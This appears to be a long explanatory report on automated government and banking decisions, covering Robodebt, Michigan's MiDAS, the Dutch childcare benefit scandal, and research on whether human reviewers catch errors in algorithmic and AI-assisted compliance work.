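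Recipients therefore had to do the checking. They had to find payslips and bank statements, sometimes several years old, although the department had the power to demand these documents itself. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that this effectively reversed the burden of proof. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might have needed records from a café that had closed long ago. Those who did not respond could face debt collectors.

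The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mothers told the inquiry about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

#### Five years of warnings

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the department, told a supervisor that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" and called this a fraudulent act, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Taylor had seen the problem in the files but had no power to stop the scheme. The department continued with it even though tribunals ruled against averaging in many individual cases.

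Outside oversight failed partly because officials misled the overseers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the system in 2017 and concluded that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled that investigation, and that another official, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues in a second department while the government was preparing the scheme in 2015. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct, cleared the other four people it investigated of corruption, and found too little admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution.

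The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method broke the law. In 2020 it agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, announced a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

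A Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from Prime Minister Albanese and colleagues, quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### The Dutch risk score

The Dutch tax office kept an employee at the step where Australia had removed one. It paid childcare benefit to parents in advance, and from 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications to check. The model learned from past cases and gave each application a score. It sent the highest-scoring applications to a caseworker to decide, the same division between sorting and deciding described for banks.

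Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the caseworker received no explanation of the risk score. Suppose a mother's application scored high because of her income and nationality. The caseworker would know only that her score was high, and would have to search the whole file for a reason. A small gap, such as a missing receipt, might then look like fraud and seem to confirm the score. A caseworker in this position can check whether the documents are complete but can't judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

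One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax office didn't need to use nationality this way to assess risk. The authority later fined the office €2.75 million. A model with this indicator can flag more foreign parents for checks even if they make no more mistakes than Dutch parents. The extra checks will find more errors, which can seem to confirm that foreign parents are a greater risk.

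The model accounts for only part of the scandal. Officials also investigated parents in groups, stopping payments to many customers of a childcare agency because they suspected the agency. Officials made these decisions themselves, sometimes with little more evidence against a family than the name of its childminder's agency.

The office then interpreted the law so strictly that small errors could ruin families financially. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the office often took back the entire benefit. A family that received €10,000 and could prove it had paid only €1,900 of its own €2,000 share might have to repay all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this approach until October 2019.

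In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of 232 families and called for compensation. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer there, wrote the same year that the office was in the wrong and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation. They were harmed by the system as a whole, so their number, unlike the Michigan figures for MiDAS, doesn't give an error rate for the risk model.

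### Faults in the rules and in the software

Flawless programming would not have prevented most of these errors. In Michigan the agency controlled the logic trees, and the software company coded what the agency gave it. Robodebt's computers divided by 26 as instructed, but the instruction conflicted with the law. Dutch parents had to repay whole benefits because of how officials and judges interpreted a statute, and a caseworker could have applied the same rule by hand.

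The software also added some faults of its own. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the *Detroit Free Press*, which suggest that a failure in importing data meant MiDAS often issued accusations based on incomplete information. In the Netherlands, the use of nationality and the unexplained scores were model design choices that the tax office could have changed without a new law.

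Automation also let agencies apply bad rules to more people. An Australian official who had to contact an employer about each mismatch could pursue only so many people, and might notice that the wages came from a different part of the year. Sending a letter that told the recipient to find the payslips took almost no staff time. In Michigan, the fund that received penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The agency's mistakes were profitable until somebody challenged them, though this doesn't prove that the agency accused people to raise money.

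Employees did sometimes get automated decisions stopped. Michigan's director switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, because staff said the system was finding fraud too often. But an agency lawyer, Stephen Geskey, testified that earlier recommendations against the fraud rules "went unheeded", according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Australia took about five years to act on its lawyers' first warning. Private companies can be slow too. TransUnion, for example, was slow to start comparing dates of birth.

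The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the department consult frontline staff while designing new programmes and respond to their feedback afterwards. It also recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, and that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Reviews help one person at a time, but an expert who saw the instruction to divide annual income by 26 could have found Robodebt's central mistake without examining individual cases.

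## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of the machine's mistakes and miss many others. They do best when they know something about the case that the software doesn't, can overrule it, and have time to examine the case. Without these conditions, a review can leave an error in place while making people more confident in the result. Michigan's investigators, for example, had to follow the same flow charts as the software, and the state later reversed 44 percent of the fraud findings they took part in.

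Most of the evidence comes from lending, child protection, the courts and online experiments. None of the studies described here tested people who review sanctions or money-laundering alerts, so any conclusion about those reviewers is an inference from other work.

### Why reviewers agree with the machine

Suppose the software gives Karim Haddad a high risk score after a payment from the sale of his mother's flat and recommends closing his account. If the reviewer agrees, she clicks once. If she disagrees, she has to find the record of the sale, write down why it explains the payment, and perhaps persuade a manager. The bank will ask why she overruled the score if Haddad turns out to be laundering money, but it will probably never find out if she closes an innocent man's account.

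Automation bias can lead her to make two kinds of error. She makes an error of commission if she follows a wrong output despite evidence against it, for example by closing Haddad's account even though the sale contract is on file. She makes an error of omission if she does nothing because the software raised no alert, which is how the real Kareem Hadad might get through screening. The bias affects experts as well as beginners. According to Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, it persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

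*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents stop paying attention to what they are approving after enough requests. These agents are software that carries out tasks in many steps and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research, and it isn't about banks, but an employee who signs off risk scores all day has a similar job.

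Quotas make this worse. A reviewer who must finish sixty cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. That is enough to compare two dates of birth, but probably not to trace the sale of a flat.

People also lose skills they don't use. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. If a bank's software closes every simple alert, a new reviewer may never learn what an ordinary inheritance looks like, and so will have less experience than her predecessors had when she reviews Haddad's case.

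### Why reviewers dismiss true alerts

Reviewers can also learn from experience to ignore the machine. At the invented bank described earlier, only 900 of the 50,850 alerts concern offenders. A reviewer who closes every alert unread is right 98 percent of the time, and nobody tells her when she is wrong. The loss of attention that comes from handling so many false alarms is called alert fatigue.

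Suppose the bank has more careful reviewers, who clear 95 percent of the innocent customers and keep 80 percent of the offenders. The bank is left with 720 offenders and about 2,500 innocent customers, so precision rises from 1.8 to 22 percent. This greatly helps customers like Haddad. But the reviewers also close 180 true alerts, and the share of all offenders that the bank catches falls from 90 to 72 percent.

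About 95 percent of these reviewers' decisions are correct, a lower share than for the colleague who reads nothing. A bank that judged its staff by this measure would therefore wrongly reward that colleague over the reviewers.

Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that studies of automation bias mostly concern questions with an answer someone could in principle check, such as a medical diagnosis, while studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern predictions about the future. On that pattern, reviewers would trust a sanctions match too much, since whether Haddad is the listed man can be checked, and trust a risk score too little, since it is a prediction. But sanctions reviewers also see almost nothing except false matches,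 which should make them trust matches less. The same person could easily dismiss name matches and approve account closures on the same day without properly checking either.

### Experiments in which people missed errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions and had to mark the figure above each one, labelled "according to the AI", as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written these figures themselves to control the errors.

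The researchers varied three things at random. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected an answer, while the others only had to reject it. The first three answers each participant saw were either all right or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a 75 pence bonus by finishing in the most accurate tenth. The researchers scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong answers.

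People who had to supply the right figure let more errors through but rejected fewer correct answers. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for people who did not have to, and a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. Neither the bonus nor the first three answers made a clear difference.

A bank that makes reviewers justify every override may therefore get fewer good overrides as well as fewer bad ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the machine recommends. If it recommends closing accounts, fewer overrides mean fewer people in Haddad's position keep their accounts.

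The kind of error mattered much more than the incentives. Participants caught 82 percent of apparent typing errors and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules, although the rules were on every screen. In one table, a correct answer looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21 percent accepted it. Human checkers seem to be much better at spotting slips than at spotting figures that someone copied accurately but should not have used, such as the averaged wages in Michigan.

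People who distrusted AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct answers. Only 1,230 participants answered the survey about their attitudes, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so hiring sceptics might not produce the same benefit.

The participants were paid online workers with no training beyond a short tutorial. The AI was also wrong far more often than a bank would tolerate in an identity check, so someone who rejected all seven of its answers would have scored 57 percent. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which errors people overlook than of how many a trained reviewer would catch.

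#### Risk scores and the people who see them

In earlier experiments, Green and Chen asked online workers to make predictions about criminal defendants awaiting trial and people applying for loans, with a statistical risk-scoring tool to help (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, 2019). Almost every way of presenting the tool made the predictions more accurate. But the participants could not tell how accurate the tool or their own predictions were, and they didn't rely on the tool more when it performed better. They also responded to its advice differently depending on race. The gain in accuracy seems to have come from using a good tool, since the participants showed no sign of knowing when it was wrong.

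A later experiment found that risk scores improved people's predictions but also changed how much weight they gave to risk when making decisions. Predicting whether a defendant will break the terms of release is a different task from deciding whether to release them, because whoever decides must also consider the harm of keeping someone in jail. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested both tasks with 2,140 members of the public. In the bail cases, the change in weighting increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9 percent. In a second set of cases, about government loans for home improvements, it reduced the aid that participants awarded by 8.3 percent.

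If compliance reviewers react the same way, even an accurate score could harm Haddad. A reviewer who sees it might think more about the risk he poses and less about how he will pay his rent without an account.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of many studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. This is a demanding standard, because a reviewer with software can beat an unaided reviewer and still do worse than the software alone. The combination did better where people alone had outperformed the AI. Many later findings fit this pattern, as researchers moved from online volunteers and invented cases to professionals making real decisions.

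### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who worked on both sets of risk-score experiments, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued from the research on human reviewers that people can't reliably do what these documents ask.

Green cites a trial of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers believed the computer's matches about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges, by contrast, often overruled software that recommended releasing a defendant, and were more likely to be harsh when the defendant was Black. Explaining the software's output doesn't reliably help, because an explanation can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

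His more original claim is that oversight rules can lead people to accept a bad system. When critics object to software with known faults, an agency can reassure them by saying that an employee will make the final decision. The agency then introduces the software, and the employee fails to catch its mistakes. When the harm comes to light, the employee gets the blame, although managers chose the software and designed the job. TransUnion's contracts with car dealers had a similar effect, because the company could point to a human check that nobody was carrying out.

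Green argues that an agency should fix or stop using a system that is safe only when people often overrule it, not that software should decide alone. He also argues that an agency that promises human oversight should have to show, before adopting the software, that this kind of oversight works.

The first half of his argument now looks too sweeping. It relied heavily on online experiments with members of the public and on evidence from American courts, and some professionals have since done better. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often overrule the tools, so blind deference is not the usual problem in court, but there is little evidence on when overruling them improves decisions.

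The second half of Green's argument, that agencies use oversight to excuse bad software, has held up better, though Green supported it with examples and did not measure how often this happens. The success of reviewers in one county doesn't justify a rule that only requires a person to be present, because that rule would also permit a reviewer with eight minutes and no access to the file.

### The call screeners of Allegheny County

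Green mentioned one exception. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and its call screeners decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score most reports from 1 to 20. The score reflects the predicted risk that a child will go into foster care or that someone will report the family again. If the predicted risk of foster care is high enough, the screener can decide not to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

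The county later discovered that a fault had made the tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the scores the screeners saw with the scores the tool should have shown, in 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

The screeners often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, since social workers offered services after an investigation in more than half of the underscored cases, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

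The screeners were worse at noticing and correcting scores that were too high, the error that would hurt Haddad. Below the highest band, they treated such reports much like correctly scored ones. They investigated 57 percent of the reports that the tool wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66 percent of all the reports it marked this way. Some families in the wrongly marked reports may have needed a visit for other reasons.

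De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the successes. The screeners knew what the caller had said and could open the underlying records, which were still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, and they left open whether staff trained after 2016 would do as well.

#### The racial gap

Another study of the same screeners is often cited for finding that they narrowed a racial gap from 20 percent to 9 percent. The gap is the difference between the shares of Black and white children whose reports are investigated. The 20 percent figure is hypothetical, since it assumes the county followed the tool automatically. The 9 percent figure comes from the screeners' actual decisions.

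After the county supplied better data, the researchers repeated their analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The main finding held: the gap was 17.9 percentage points for the tool alone and 7.1 points for the screeners using it. But in the same data, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so the screeners mostly stopped the tool from widening the gap and did little to reduce the existing one.

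A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the screeners made fewer mistakes. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners, while in the new one it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can tell from their data which was better.

#### A randomised trial

The strongest evidence from child protection is a randomised trial in another American county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a score similar to Allegheny's. The trial had a sample of 4,681 and used hospital records to track what happened to the children afterwards.

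Children in the group where teams saw the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated no more often overall, and they did not simply investigate the highest scorers. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation and recent changes at home.

The trial shows that good reviewers can do better with a software tool. It didn't test the tool alone, because the agency could not let it decide without a reviewer. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the tool would have done by itself, and concluded that the workers using it probably did better. They consider this consistent with Vaccaro's meta-analysis, because the workers had information the tool lacked and understood what went into its score.

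### Lenders, bankers and admissions officers

Lending is closer to Haddad's situation. At a company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that lends to small businesses, loan officers decided alone until 2020 and software decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the officers have made the decisions with access to the software's recommendations. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) estimated what each of 18,490 loans that the officers approved in 2024 would have earned on the software's terms. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the software's, and the officers did better on 57 percent of them.

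The reviewers added most when their notes recorded information the software was unlikely to have, such as a son's offer to help a borrower with the interest or a family's debt from renovating its home. These details helped even though the software used about 20,000 variables.

The officers added less value, or lost money, when they came from the same town as the borrower. They also did worse at the busiest times of day, around national holidays, and when they had fallen behind their colleagues in approving loans. A large screen in the meeting room showed everyone who was behind. The largest loss among the factors tested came when borrowers already had loans elsewhere. The software has an advantage in such cases, but some officers preferred their own judgement. One said that after more than ten years in the job, they knew better than the model.

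In July 2024 the company began to judge officers by how many of their loans went bad as well as by how many they approved. After that, some of the personal details in their notes became more valuable, and most of the loss from hometown ties disappeared. But losses grew at busy times and among officers who had fallen behind. Other things may have changed in the same months, but the pattern makes sense, since the new measure gave officers a reason to be careful but no extra time.

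Chen and colleagues compare the officers with the software using a model, which assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on either set of terms. The officers also lent larger sums at lower interest rates, so part of their advantage may come from lending more. A bigger limitation here is that the study includes only approved loans. It can show that officers approved some good borrowers whom the software would have rejected, but not how many good borrowers they turned away.

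#### Random review at LendingClub

Reviewers usually see the most doubtful cases, which makes it hard to compare their results with the machine's. The American lender LendingClub avoided this problem by randomly choosing some borrowers for verification, during which staff could review the software's decision. *Second Opinions* (2026) compares borrowers with identical credit profiles and finds that human review led to higher interest rates. The reviewers' changes also improved on the AI's predictions of who would later default. The paper attributes this to better detection of risk and rejects the explanation that the higher rates caused the defaults.

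These reviewers caught some of the machine's mistakes, but mostly those in the borrower's favour. Some of the increases may also have come from caution, because staff were unsure about the AI or worried about their own position. Compliance reviewers who behaved this way would catch more offenders but also make things harder for innocent customers.

#### The banker's name on the advice

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks, in which software produced investment advice and bankers had the final say over it. The bankers changed the advice, but on average the final version was no worse than the software's. The experiment is mainly about trust, though it is sometimes cited in favour of human review.

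The researchers then offered real customers money to invest and randomly assigned them to receive advice from the AI or from bankers working with it. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had been involved, especially for riskier investments, and they earned more as a result. They didn't seem to believe the banker had improved the advice, and Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to emotional trust in a human.

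This worked out well because the advice was good. A banker's involvement would have made bad advice more persuasive too. The false sense of security that Green describes may therefore also arise on a smaller scale. A customer who hears that a specialist has examined his case may accept a wrongful closure that he would have challenged if he had thought that software made the decision.

#### Two scores for the same applicant

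*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether admissions officers defer to a model's score. Officers at a selective American university read 19,545 applications, each accompanied by a score from one of two models. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70 percent of applicants, and chance determined which score an officer saw. Seeing the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to whether an applicant got in.

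The officers were not rubber-stamping the scores. They had essays and references to read, and the university used no score as a cut-off. But neither score was known to be wrong, so the experiment can't show that the officers would catch a mistake. The scores also had so little effect that it is unclear what they were for.

### When review helps

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a simple notation that helps to explain why these results differ. *X* is the information recorded about a case, *U* is information that only the person has, and *ε* is noise, such as tiredness or an irrelevant impression. *f* and *g* are the ways in which the machine and the person turn information into a prediction:

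machine's prediction = f(X)

person's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

For Haddad, *X* includes the size of the payment and *U* might be the contract for the sale of the flat. If *U* is empty, the reviewer can improve on the machine only by using the same records better or by noticing that a record is wrong. Otherwise she mainly adds noise. If *U* contains the contract, she can correct a mistake that more computing would not fix, provided the bank lets her and she has time to read the contract.

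The table compares this explanation with the evidence.

| Setting | What the person had that the machine lacked | Power to overrule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings | Sometimes the claimant's explanation | Little | State reversed 44% |
| Emissions figures | The rules and the original table | Full | Caught slips, missed errors about the rules |
| Online bail and loan tests | No contact with the person concerned | Full | Could not judge the tool's accuracy |
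| Allegheny hotline | The call and the correct records | Supervisor's approval needed for some cases | Noticed many low scores, fewer high ones |
| Child protection trial | The new allegation | Full | Fewer injuries |
| Zhejiang lender | Personal circumstances | Full | Higher estimated profit, but less when rushed |
| LendingClub | Perhaps nothing | Could change the rate | Found more risk, charged more |
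| German savings bank | Unclear | Final say | Advice about as good as before |
| University admissions | Essays and references | Full | Ignored differences between scores |

The Zhejiang lender fits the explanation best, because the same officers did better with private information and worse under pressure. The emissions experiment also suggests that time helps. Once the researchers allowed for other differences between participants, those who took longer missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct answers. Michigan fits too, since its investigators could do little with whatever a claimant told them. The savings bank and university studies can't really test the explanation, because neither measured whether people caught errors.

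The LendingClub result is harder to explain by extra information because, according to *Second Opinions*, the reviewers did better by interpreting the same information differently. Extra information is therefore useful but not always necessary. It may be enough that the reviewer and the software make different mistakes.

The emissions experiment suggests that access to the source material isn't enough either. Participants had the original table and the rules, and were free to reject any answer, but most still missed the errors that they needed to understand the rules to spot. They lacked expertise, which the Allegheny screeners had gained before they started using the tool.

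Judges are the most awkward case because they see the defendant in person, have full authority, and know the law, yet many of their overrides appear to make things worse. Some of what they learn in court may be noise or prejudice. Incentives probably contribute too, because a released defendant who commits a crime can embarrass a judge, while nobody can identify the jailed defendant who would have behaved well. A reviewer who wants to help Haddad faces the same incentives.

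To catch the machine's mistakes, reviewers also need the expertise to recognise them and a reason to care about both false positives and false negatives.

### How much applies to compliance

Some compliance work easily meets these conditions, such as comparing dates of birth after the software has matched two people by name alone. Once the software also compares dates, the reviewer has less to add. The remaining alerts will have missing or similar details, and she may need to ask Haddad for a document to resolve them.

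A payment alert is more like a loan application in Zhejiang, because the explanation is often not in the bank's data. The reviewer can help if the sale contract is on file or she can ask for it. A risk score gives her the least information. If she sees only the score and the records behind it, she is in much the same position as the participants in the online experiments, though she has more training.

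The lending and child protection results may still overstate how well human reviewers would do in compliance. A bad loan eventually leads to a missed payment, so lenders can find out which officers have good judgement, and Grimon and Mills could check outcomes in hospital records. A reviewer who wrongly closes an alert on the real Hadad gets no such feedback, so she can't learn from the mistake.

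Offenders are also much rarer than families who need help. The child protection teams investigated about 30 percent of the reports they discussed, while a sanctions reviewer might work for years without finding a listed person. The Allegheny screeners' success is therefore weak evidence that anyone can stay alert through thousands of false matches.

A controlled study of compliance reviewers would have to use alerts that the researchers already knew to be true or false. Banks have millions of false matches that it could use, but confirmed offenders would be much harder to find, and those a bank has caught may not resemble the ones it misses.

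## What is the case for relying on machines more?

Two people often judge the same alert differently, a backlog of alerts can last for months, and a bank can test a program far more thoroughly than it can test a reviewer. Newer software also flags fewer innocent customers. These are strong reasons to let machines sort alerts, gather evidence and check lists, but much weaker reasons to let them close difficult alerts or refuse customers on their own.

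### The same alert, different answers

The best evidence on compliance reviewers comes from an unnamed financial institution, where 21 junior and 21 senior investigators judged the same 1,000 real money-laundering alerts (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting*, 2021, revised 2026). About 19 percent of the alerts deserved escalation. The juniors were right 74.7 percent of the time on average, and the seniors 84 percent. The weakest junior scored 64 percent and the best senior almost 90.

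Someone who closed all 1,000 alerts unread would have scored 80.8 percent, more than the average junior. That person would also have missed every offender, so the comparison reflects the limits of accuracy as a measure more than the juniors' ability. The variation between colleagues is more worrying. If two average juniors made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 38 percent of alerts, and two average seniors on about 27 percent. The real figures would be lower if everybody got some of the same alerts wrong.

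The investigators knew the bank was testing them, which may have made them more careful than usual. People also decided what the right answers were, so the benchmark probably contains some human error.

A bank could reduce the inconsistency by having investigators vote on each alert, one after another, until one answer leads by a set margin. Let *a* be the chance that each investigator is right and *m* the margin. If their errors are independent:

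chance that the winning answer is right = rᵐ ÷ (1 + rᵐ), where r = a ÷ (1 − a)

For the seniors, *r* is 5.25, and an answer with a margin of three is right 99.3 percent of the time. But reaching that margin takes more than four senior reviews per alert on average, which few banks would pay for.

Smaller pieces of evidence also support relying on machines more. For *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a junior and a senior anti-money-laundering practitioner marked the same 28 AI explanations of possible laundering. On one step of the reasoning, the junior passed 27 and the senior passed 19, although they agreed almost completely on the simpler steps. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) on Monzo reports that an outside expert read 30 cases that the bank's staff had not escalated and disagreed with 14 of the outcomes. In the first half of 2019, Monzo recorded 45 percent of its transaction alerts as "undecided".

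Monzo had given its reviewers little guidance, and its system didn't show them which payment had triggered an alert. Some of the inconsistency was therefore the bank's fault, and better instructions might have reduced it without more automation.

Managers tend to underestimate how much their staff's judgements vary. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied insurance underwriters and found that their judgements varied by about 55 percent, while executives had expected about 10 percent, according to Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. Kahneman suggested that a firm in this position ask whether a simple judgement needs a person, since a rule, an algorithm or even a checklist might do.

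### Waiting for a person

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes that an analyst needs 20 minutes for each alert and has six productive hours a day, enough for 18 alerts. At that rate, ten analysts would need 282 working days to read the invented bank's 50,850 alerts. If the bank restricted Haddad's account until somebody reached his file, he could wait more than a year. With the better system, which raised 5,895 alerts, the same team would finish in 33 working days.

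Real banks also fall behind on checks. In November 2022 Starling, an app-based British bank, raised its own financial-crime risk rating to "red", partly because of a backlog of customer reviews and screening alerts, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). Monzo had a backlog of checks on possible politically exposed persons, people whose public positions make corruption a greater risk. It let them use their accounts before the checks were done, so the delay helped any corrupt official among them. A bank protects itself better by making customers wait for the checks, but this also holds up honest customers.

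Neither notice measures how much delay harms honest applicants. The harm presumably depends on whether they have another account, and most people whom British banks drop seem to have one.

### Prejudice that a bank can test for

Evidence on judges, and on loan officers from the borrower's home town, suggests that reviewers bring prejudices to their work. Nobody seems to have measured this well among compliance staff, but there is no obvious reason they would be immune.

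Software can be biased too, as the Dutch risk model was, but its bias is easier to test for. A bank can run Haddad's file twice, changing only his name, and compare the results. The same test wouldn't work on a human reviewer, who would remember the first file. The test takes little effort, but it protects customers only if the bank runs it and acts on what it finds.

### From fixed rules to learned models

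A fixed rule checks one or two facts, such as three cash deposits in three weeks. A learned model uses combinations of facts that have distinguished confirmed offenders from other customers. It might give little weight to a restaurant's deposits alone, but more if the account is new and the money leaves within hours. Network analysis adds the customer's connections, such as payments to people the bank has already reported.

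The Singaporean bank OCBC has published unusually detailed results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe its system for finding money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. It works in four steps:

1. A model built from many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, examines 280 features of a customer's record and estimates the probability that the customer is a mule.
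2. If the probability is above 80 percent, a second program calculates how much each feature contributed.
3. A language model turns the ten largest contributions into a written explanation.
4. An analyst reads the explanation and the file and decides.

Before the change, analysts confirmed a mule in 61 percent of alerts. In the new system's first month, they did so in 89 percent, even though monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. On those figures, confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month, while wrongly flagged customers fell from about 82 to 33.

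The evidence covers one bank, one month and three analysts. The old figure combines five different reports, and nobody assigned alerts to the two systems at random. Zhang and colleagues also say that analysts reviewed 100 cases a week, which doesn't match 302 a month. More importantly, the analysts read the machine's reasons for flagging each customer before they confirmed the alerts, so the 89 percent may include customers whose alerts they confirmed partly because the explanation was persuasive.

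The high threshold helps to explain the precision. The model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week and sends only the most suspicious to the analysts. In tests on past cases, it missed about one in five known mules, and nobody knows how many mules the bank had never identified. The model in the Rwandan study is also designed to find the most likely cases rather than most laundering.

Age was the most influential feature in OCBC's model, which was more likely to flag older customers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recruiters may find older people easier to exploit, but they accept that using age requires monitoring. The claim that software makes prejudice easier to detect holds up here, because a human reviewer who distrusted older customers might never have admitted it.

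The written explanations are less reassuring. The bank compared three language models on 20 alerts, and all three sometimes exaggerated how much a feature had contributed, occasionally by a factor of ten. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the bank didn't test explanations of alerts about innocent people. Each explanation must list red flags and the reasons for them. Haddad's might accurately report a sudden rise in money received, but it wouldn't mention the sale of his mother's flat, which isn't among the model's features.

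### Language models that gather the evidence

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes a method that deals with this weakness better. The software first collects numbered pieces of evidence, including the customer's records, the payments, the bank's policies and similar past cases. A language model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. It must cite evidence for each claim and separately list any evidence that is missing or contradicts the suspicion. Another program checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match, and sends faulty answers back for correction.

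The last stage is a counterfactual check, which changes one fact and runs the case again. Suppose the model recommends clearing Haddad because of the sale contract. If the check removes the contract and the model still recommends clearing him for the same reason, the contract wasn't supporting the recommendation.

Torres and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones:

| Method | Precision | Suspicious alerts escalated | Cited evidence that existed |
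|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% | – |
| Learned model using account totals | 42% | 66% | – |
| Learned model using payment networks | 46% | 71% | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 62% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% | 96% |
| The same, with counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 98% |

For every 100 suspicious alerts they escalate, the fixed rules also escalate about 456 innocent ones. The full method escalates about 89, but it misses a few more offenders. Without evidence, the language model did worse than both learned models, and most of its improvement came from adding that evidence. The counterfactual checks improved precision less, but they made the stated reasons more trustworthy. When the researchers removed a key piece of evidence, the full method adjusted properly 76 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent without the checks.

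All of these results come from artificial data. The main dataset contains 20,000 alerts generated from a statistical model of a Danish bank's records, and the researchers used a program to write the past case notes. Real files have missing documents, unclear letters and poor explanations from customers. No experienced investigators judged the method's explanations. Torres and colleagues recommend testing the method on a bank's past alerts before using it, and keeping human approval afterwards.

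### Agents as reviewers

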